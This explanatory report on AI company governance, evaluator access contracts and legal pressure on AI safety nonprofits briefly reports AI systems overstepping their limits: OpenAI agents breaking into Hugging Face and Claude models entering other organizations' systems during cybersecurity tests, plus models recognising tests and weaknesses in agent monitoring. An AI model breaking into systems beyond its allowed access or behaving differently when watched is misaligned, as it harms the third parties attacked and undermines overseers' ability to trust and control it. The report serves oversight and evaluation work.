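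| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation still holds the special shares that carry this power |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | The rule is in the company's charter, but critics doubt that OpenAI always followed it |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The committee has formally requested two delays |
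| A second Foundation director stays off the company's board | Paul Christiano joined on those terms in September |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, without charge | Critics found no public evidence of staff dedicated to oversight |
| The Foundation must approve a change of mission or a sale of the main assets | Critics found no sign of a breach |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | OpenAI had not published its first report by September |

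The second condition is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who may balance profit against the public benefit as they reasonably see fit. An OpenAI director deciding whether to hold back a model that can break into computer networks is not allowed to consider the lost revenue, but may consider revenue when setting the price of a subscription. The rule is less clear for cases between these, because OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue.

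California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a state court in San Francisco, but members of the public can't sue under it. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in the Foundation's power to appoint directors. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. The Foundation's board may also give up the Foundation's special shares, which would end its control of the company.

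### The safety committee and the shared board

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The attorneys general also required a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't join the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

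Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested" a delay twice, and that its requests for information had held up other models. This is the best public evidence that a developer's structure has affected releases, but the public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long. Kolter also recalled no pushback, so the committee hasn't visibly tested its power against executives who disagreed.

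The committee looks less effective in the events that led to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face that summer. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the agents but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on those tests, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

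Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Staff, not directors, seem to have made most of these choices, and a committee of part-time directors can't review every test. The directors' duty to consider only the mission has little effect on decisions that never reach them. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, notes that California's attorney general is investigating the incident.

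Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. If the company's directors handled a safety problem badly, the Foundation's board would be responsible for replacing them, but most of its members would be judging their own conduct. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Shared directors do learn about problems directly, without waiting for management to brief a second board.

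Christiano is the second exception, after Kolter. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the safety committee. He probably strengthens the committee more than another executive from a large company would have. The two directors OpenAI appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that buy OpenAI's products.

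Other directors have conflicts too. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

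Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". His description matches where the staff work, but it omits the Foundation role that the attorneys general worked hardest to preserve.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it money and left its board in 2018. He later sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, mainly for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that they had used a charity to make themselves rich. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

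On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury in Oakland found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it and said that substantial evidence supported it.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided the main dispute, which was whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust. The verdict also left open whether Musk's donations were unconditional, as OpenAI's lawyers had argued, and whether the Foundation received a fair price in 2025. Musk dismissed the result as a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). An appeal would probably depend on when the time limit began, and even if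 Musk won, he might only get another trial.

The two attorneys general were not parties to the case and keep their own powers over the Foundation. The practical lesson for a donor to a smaller AI safety group is to put any conditions in a signed grant agreement and act quickly if the group breaks them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic began as a company, so no charity controls it and it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The first five, in 2023, were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Christiano, who left the following year for a government post. Later appointees have included Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino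 Cuéllar, who both run foreign policy think tanks. The trustees choose their own successors.

The trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. It could fill one of five board seats at first and gained more over time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, says that directors elected by the trust will make up a majority of the board. Directors the trust has chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent.

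Class T shares carry no general vote and no right to profits. The trustees' main power is to change the directors, and through them the chief executive. Unlike OpenAI's committee, they have no right to approve each model. The directors they elect owe the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. A director chosen by the trust could lawfully vote to release a model that the trustees would have held back.

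The trust picks most of the board, but Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, can decide most other shareholder votes. A company they own holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the first five trustees, which supports this view.

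Shareholders' power to overrule the trust existed before the share listing. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lawyers who helped design the trust write that a supermajority of shareholders can overrule it, and that the required supermajority grows as the technology becomes more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

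If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors now need the founders' help to overrule the trust. As with Luthien's founder shares, that protects the mission only as long as the founders care about it.

### Whether the structures changed decisions

The strongest test of nonprofit control came at OpenAI in November 2023, when four of the nonprofit's six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, and no investor had a vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees were also waiting to sell their stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

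Within five days, Altman had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. The nonprofit's control allowed the board to remove a chief executive whom investors wanted to keep, but not to make the removal last. Even if the board had used its authority to order the company to carry on without Altman, it couldn't have made the researchers stay.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm's review in 2024 attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave the staff very little explanation, and more of them might have supported the board if it had documented a specific danger.

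Charity law was more effective in 2025, when the attorneys general made OpenAI drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had become a charity ten years earlier, when it was a small research laboratory, and it still couldn't give up that status without their cooperation. The attorneys general protected the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and the duty on safety, but they let OpenAI remove the profit caps, which ended the nonprofit's claim on the largest profits.

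Anthropic's most notable act of restraint came from its management. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

The law allowed this delay but did not require it. Anthropic's directors may accept lower profits for the sake of the public benefit, and the founders' votes make it hard for unhappy shareholders to replace them. This structure made delaying safer for the executives, but the directors could also lawfully have started training on schedule. According to Mowshowitz, the registration statement had treated slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic delayed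 its own training five weeks later.

OpenAI, which has a different structure, also slowed down in 2026. In August, it paused some training and testing after the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. The two companies' similar behavior suggests new dangers and the executives' judgment mattered more than who appoints the board.

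OpenAI's written policies show how much it can matter whether a commitment is a legal duty or a voluntary choice. Its Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this second policy, but Not For Private Gain found that the policy omits the commitment to stop. The second policy also applies mostly to models OpenAI releases, while the voluntary one covers models used internally as well.

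### Arguments for and against these designs

An AI company's owners would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster, and supporters argue that directors who answer to a charity or a trust can take the rest into account. The structure can also help executives who already want to be careful, because investors have fewer ways to punish them. The trust's designers call it "a kind of modest experiment" and hope that it can serve both profit and the public good.

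Critics doubt that an independent board can hold out against people the company can't replace. A developer depends on a few hundred researchers, a supplier of computing power and investors who keep putting in money. Any of them can threaten to leave, whatever the charter requires. Investors also know the terms, and may not put in billions of dollars without a way out. An academic paper covered by Fortune (2026) rated Anthropic's design above OpenAI's, but concluded that neither had resolved the tension between the mission and the money.

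A nonprofit board that can resist investors is also hard to hold accountable for its mistakes, because no shareholders can vote it out. OpenAI's revised structure reduces this problem by giving two attorneys general a continuing role, but how much this helps depends on how closely they monitor the company.

Competition limits what all of these designs can achieve. If a trust makes one company wait while its rivals carry on, the public may gain little, and the careful company may lose the money and staff that gave it influence. Supporters can reply that a delay still helps if the company's own model is dangerous. This argument is strong for a fault that only one developer's model has, but much weaker for abilities that every leading model will soon share. A law that applies to all developers would do more about those shared abilities than a better board at one company.

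### Share listings and what evaluators can rely on

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The founders' voting power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from some of its rules on independent directors.

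The listing makes it far easier for shareholders to sue over the duty to balance profit and public benefit. At a private company worth $2 trillion, they would need a 2% stake, worth $40 billion, but at a listed one they need only $2 million of shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price. Either a group of safety-minded shareholders or a hedge fund that thinks Anthropic is too cautious could afford that. Both would have trouble winning, since Delaware law gives directors so much discretion.

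OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Its critics want it to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the safety committee's rights will remain in place after the listing. One expert told Fortune that if the structure lowers the price investors will pay, OpenAI may well ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Ten other state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at Altman's business dealings before any sale.

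The example group can still make some use of these bodies. If it finds a dangerous ability in an OpenAI model, it can send the result to the safety committee, whose members are not allowed to weigh the cost of a delay. At Anthropic, it can write to the trustees. Neither body has to reply, publish the finding or act on it. The group should assume that the developer's managers will decide what happens next, and should secure any rights it needs from them by contract before testing starts.

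## Agreeing confidentiality and independence with AI companies

An evaluator can't test an unreleased model or read a developer's internal records unless the developer grants access. The two sides usually set the terms in an access contract. This contract influences what the public learns more than the evaluator's legal form or whether the developer pays. Its main weakness is that the developer can decline to sign the next one.

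Evaluators don't need a contract to study models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports that METR has produced since 2023, 12 in partnership with developers and three without any company's involvement. Those three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers had released the weights. An evaluator can't study an unreleased Claude or GPT model without the developer's involvement.

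### What the evaluator may see

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the model's written reasoning. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings and most of the developer's documentation.

Limiting an evaluator's access puts fewer of the developer's secrets at risk and gives a small evaluator less to guard, but the evaluator can then easily miss a danger. Models sometimes recognize a test, so good behavior during one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. METR (2026) raised that problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major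 incident.

Embedded evaluators have the deepest access and can see roughly what an employee can. Apollo Research made the case for them in a series of posts that began on September 29, 2026. It argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. About two weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

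Giving outside evaluators access can help even before they have read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission. Anthropic's first search found only three, and its staff came across the records that led to the fourth while gathering material for METR.

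All four break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests that the same evaluation partner had built, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. An access contract should therefore settle who is responsible if a test goes wrong. A charity with a $4 million budget could hardly pay for the damage to another company's servers.

Developers also have good reason to ask how an evaluator protects what it learns. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026, although the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model METR is testing, and they refer to it by an animal codename, even among themselves.

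Under the same policy, METR's staff must base any comment about a developer on public information. A researcher who knows from confidential work that a company's public claim is misleading therefore can't say so in an interview. Few developers would share much without a rule like this. But the rule means most of what METR knows can reach the public only through its official reports, which makes the terms for those reports very important.

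### Who controls publication

METR has worked under at least four sets of publication terms.

| Work | What the developer could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Keep everything secret under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing outside the companies without permission |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed | Write the public report without company editing |
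| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Publish what Anthropic allowed |
| Reports on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it |

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it had no right to disclose its findings.

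A veto over publication is the easiest term for an AI company to accept, and it may persuade a cautious company to share more. It also distorts the public record, because a company has more reason to block a critical review than a favorable one. Readers of the published reviews can't tell how many others the company blocked.

Redaction rights do less harm if they cover only confidential facts and not the conclusions. According to METR, the four companies in the early 2026 pilot had redaction rights limited in this way. METR gave each company a private report and then wrote a public one covering all four.

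An evaluator with the right to say that something is missing from its report can show readers how far they have to rely on its judgment, without revealing the developer's secrets. It can also use that right to reassure them. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

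Developers should still see drafts because they can correct errors and spot trade secrets, but they might also soften the criticism. METR addressed this risk in March by publishing two reviews, one for each version of Anthropic's sabotage report, and recommending the review of the version it had originally received. METR (2026) also released both an original and an updated review in May, so anyone can see what changed.

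A contract should also limit publication delays. METR finished its autumn work at Anthropic on October 29 and published on November 5, so even very sensitive material doesn't need months of review. Disclosing security flaws may take longer. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents as it stood on July 21, and METR published the weaknesses on October 22. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected working systems. Software security researchers commonly allow a company 90 days for repairs, which is about how long this took. For tax reasons, a charity generally has to publish sponsored research promptly.

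### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the private version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

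METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and said so in its review without describing the examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't remove anything. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

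Two weeks later METR had better terms, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the company's forecasts. METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and seen far more than it had for the October review, so the company had more to redact.

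Comparing Anthropic's public statement with the private report shows why the private evidence matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

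A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report in a letter on December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had already argued in September against relying on private judgment. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes. That is a strong argument against trusting any single evaluator's verdict. But Anthropic also has a serious reason for secrecy, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could add to the danger. A developer could partly address both concerns by letting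 a second evaluator read the same unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but developers give it free tokens, the units of text by which they measure and charge for model use. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors cover most of its other costs. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, nearly 18 times the example group's annual budget.

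According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for evaluations because it wants AI evaluation to develop like larger, established industries. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluations.

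The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Taxpayers fund its testing, and developers give it access under voluntary agreements. The institute does have some financial ties to the companies, since Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research grant program it leads.

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
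|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity | Public benefit corporation | Part of a government department |
| Income from developers | None for assessments | Market-rate fees | None for its own testing; some support for a grant program |
| Compute credits | Free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others | Published norms bar side grants but don't mention credits | Amazon provides cloud credits to the grant program |
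| Publication | Depends on the contract; it states the redaction terms with its reports | Decides case by case; every project starts at the most private level | Depends on voluntary agreements, mostly private; publishes some results under developers' names |

Fees let an evaluator grow without waiting for donors, and they make the developer pay for checks on its own product. They also give the evaluator a reason to please the developer. Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an evaluator may still want another contract. Accounting firms have the same problem with the companies that pay them, although the law gives auditors duties that AI evaluators don't have.

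Refusing fees removes that hope, but donors must then cover the costs, and some of them may owe their wealth to AI companies. The group could also still depend on a developer for credits. If a developer gave the example group $200,000 of credits for general use, withdrawing them would hurt about as much as losing the funding for one employee. The group should count credits as income from that developer and publish their value.

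Discussing a job with an AI company can also create a conflict of interest. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a role with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A stricter group could take people off a project as soon as such talks began, but a small team might then have nobody left with the right skills.

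### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI learned how damaging a secrecy clause can be through FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard, original mathematics problems that it released in November 2024. Epoch didn't say at first that OpenAI had paid for the work. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper that day.

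OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access until around the time of the o3 launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors.

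No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it the following April, compared with the 25% reported in December. This gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the model and the test conditions had both changed. But readers needed to know about OpenAI's access to the problems to take it into account when they saw the 25% figure in December.

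Epoch then published who owned the problems and who could see them. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. Withholding the 50 solutions was the most useful change, because it let Epoch check whether OpenAI had an unfair advantage without relying on a promise.

### The OpenAI dismissals

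An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who know where the problems are. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust." It said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company didn't give further details.

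The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

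Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. They wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. Korbak could have had a duty to talk to METR and still have told it something a policy forbade. Outsiders can't tell whether he did without knowing what he shared and what the policy said. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, other employees now have reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

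The law gives little protection to employees of AI developers who share information with outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators. An access contract can give employees some protection if the developer states in writing what they may share and promises not to punish them for sharing it. The evaluator couldn't stop the developer from dismissing an employee, but it could report that the developer had broken its promise.

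### Legal form, income or contract

Legal form explains very little about what these evaluators could publish. METR was a charity both in October, when Anthropic had a veto, and in November, when METR had the right to disclose redactions. Epoch was still a project inside a charity when it agreed to keep OpenAI's funding secret. Apollo published its payment rules two months before it became a company and kept them on its website afterward. Being part of a government doesn't guarantee openness either. In May 2024, the UK institute published results for five models but identified them only by color.

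Income explains somewhat more. OpenAI could ask Epoch for secrecy because it was paying for the problems, but METR took no money from Anthropic and still couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

The contracts explain most of the difference in what reached the public, but they can't make a developer cooperate. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could tell readers this but couldn't insist on the check. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

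Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges writes that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

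Gyges is right that evaluators lack the authority of regulators. When Dario Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. The argument about independence is weaker. METR published several conclusions that Anthropic had no reason to welcome, including doubts about the company's monitoring and its warning threshold. Social ties may still have made METR gentler than an evaluator without them would have been, but outsiders can't measure that.

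Only a law could give evaluators access that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. The example group's disclosure bill could be a small step in that direction if it required developers to report which evaluators they gave access to and what kinds of findings they withheld.

### A clause checklist for the example group

The group has less bargaining power than METR, so it should point to terms that Anthropic has already accepted. It should also pay for a lawyer, as METR did when it hired the firm Neal & Leroy for its four-company pilot (2026).

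If the group can win only a few points, it should hold out for a ban on vetoes, a fixed publication date and the right to say that the developer removed something. Because it lobbies for a disclosure law, it should also refuse any promise not to criticize the developer, and needs a clause keeping its right to campaign with public information. Many research groups could do without such a clause.

The fee limit below assumes that the group sells $700,000 of published evaluations a year, split evenly among four developers. Each would pay $175,000, so losing one client would cost the group less than it spends on an average employee. The time limits are suggestions, since no standard exists.

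| Clause | What the group should ask for | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Named models, their written reasoning and enough use to finish the tests | The developer may cut off access without giving a reason |
| Test design | The group writes the test plan and keeps its own data | The developer chooses the tests |
| Draft review | 14 days for written comments on errors, trade secrets and dangerous details | The developer may rewrite conclusions |
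| Redaction | Confidential or hazardous facts only, with a reason for each | The developer has a veto |
| Delay | 30 days at most, or 90 for a security flaw that needs repair | The developer sets the publication date |
| Notice of withholding | The group may say what kind of evidence is missing and whether its findings depend on it | The redactions themselves are secret |
| Early ending | The group may say that the developer stopped or narrowed the work | The contract forbids any mention of it |
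| Payment | A fixed fee of up to $175,000 a year from each developer, with fees and credits made public | The fee depends on the result, or the funding is secret |
| Conflicts | No shares in the developer for anyone on the project, and disclosure of any job talks | The developer chooses the group's staff for the project |
| Developer's employees | Written permission to answer the group's questions, and a promise of no retaliation | Employees may speak only with a manager present |
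| Accidents | The developer covers damage from its own systems, and insurance covers the group's mistakes | The group accepts unlimited liability |
| Advocacy | Freedom to lobby and to criticize the developer, using public information | The developer must approve the group's policy positions |

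## Subpoenas, donor records and threats to tax status

A charity can keep its donors' names out of its public tax return, but a court can still order it to hand them over. In 2025 OpenAI demanded donor records from at least seven nonprofits. In 2026 politicians threatened the tax status of many more, though there is no public evidence that the IRS has examined an AI safety group.

### What each form reveals

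An exempt organization's annual return shows its income, spending, grants, lobbying and leaders' pay. The organization lists large donors on a separate form, Schedule B. The threshold for listing a donor is usually $5,000, but for a charity that passes the one-third public support test, it is 2% of that year's contributions if that is higher. If the example group raised its whole $4 million in gifts and grants, it would list only donors who gave more than $80,000.

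| Form | Names the IRS receives | Names the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Large donors | None |
| Private foundation | Large donors | The same large donors |
| Social welfare organization | None, unless the IRS inspects its records | None |
| Fiscally sponsored project | Large donors, on the sponsor's return | None |
| LLC or public benefit corporation | Its owners, or the largest ones | Usually no owners or investors |

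The public can often identify donors from the donors' own tax returns. A private foundation must list its grants, so anyone can look up what Good Ventures gave. A donor-advised fund offers more privacy, because the return names the charity that holds the account and leaves out the person who recommended the grant.

The National Taxpayers Union Foundation sued in July to stop the IRS from collecting donors' names (Cohn, 2026, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists*). States have less power to collect these names. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had violated the First Amendment by making charities file their donor lists with the attorney general, although the state can still demand an individual charity's list during an investigation.

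Companies disclose much less. A Delaware LLC gives the state little more than its own name and the name of an agent who accepts legal papers, while a PBC also names its directors. A company that sells shares privately usually files a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which shows how much it raised and who runs it but not who invested. Apollo Research voluntarily named some of its investors.

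### How a court reaches private records

A court can order a charity to produce its donor list, even though tax confidentiality stops the IRS from publishing it. In a federal lawsuit, one side's lawyer can subpoena someone outside the case without asking the judge. The records must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the request must be proportionate to the needs of the case. These rules apply to charities, companies and individuals.

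The recipient of a subpoena generally has up to 14 days to object in writing. It can then withhold the disputed records unless the other side persuades a judge to order their release. If the recipient ignores the subpoena, a court can hold it in contempt.

Advocacy groups have an extra defense against demands for their records because the First Amendment protects freedom of association. In California and other western states, someone who wants a group's private political communications may have to show that the communications are highly relevant and that the request is narrow. This defense can protect donors and campaign plans, but the group may have to pay a lawyer to argue it.

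### OpenAI's subpoenas

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against Elon Musk, accusing him of a series of attacks that included a fake takeover bid. The counterclaims gave it a legal reason to look for people helping him. It then subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists seven: Encode, the Midas Project, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

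Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests that OpenAI sent to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Five concerned possible links to Musk, some of them also covering Meta or the Future of Life Institute. One covered bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader:

- Encode's funding sources, with the name of every donor and the amount and date of each gift
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
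- all documents and communications about SB 53, the California AI safety bill, or its possible effect on OpenAI

A sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena at home that August, while legislators were still debating SB 53. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills. It asked the Midas Project for its donors and its records on OpenAI's structure. The Midas Project had one employee and an income below $75,000 the year before. It had published a long report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have exposed its sources.

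None of the seven was a party to the lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, which outsiders may do without joining a case. The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring too, wrote that none of these three had filed a brief.

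Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were working with its competitors. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and denied that they were about SB 53. He also said lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate.

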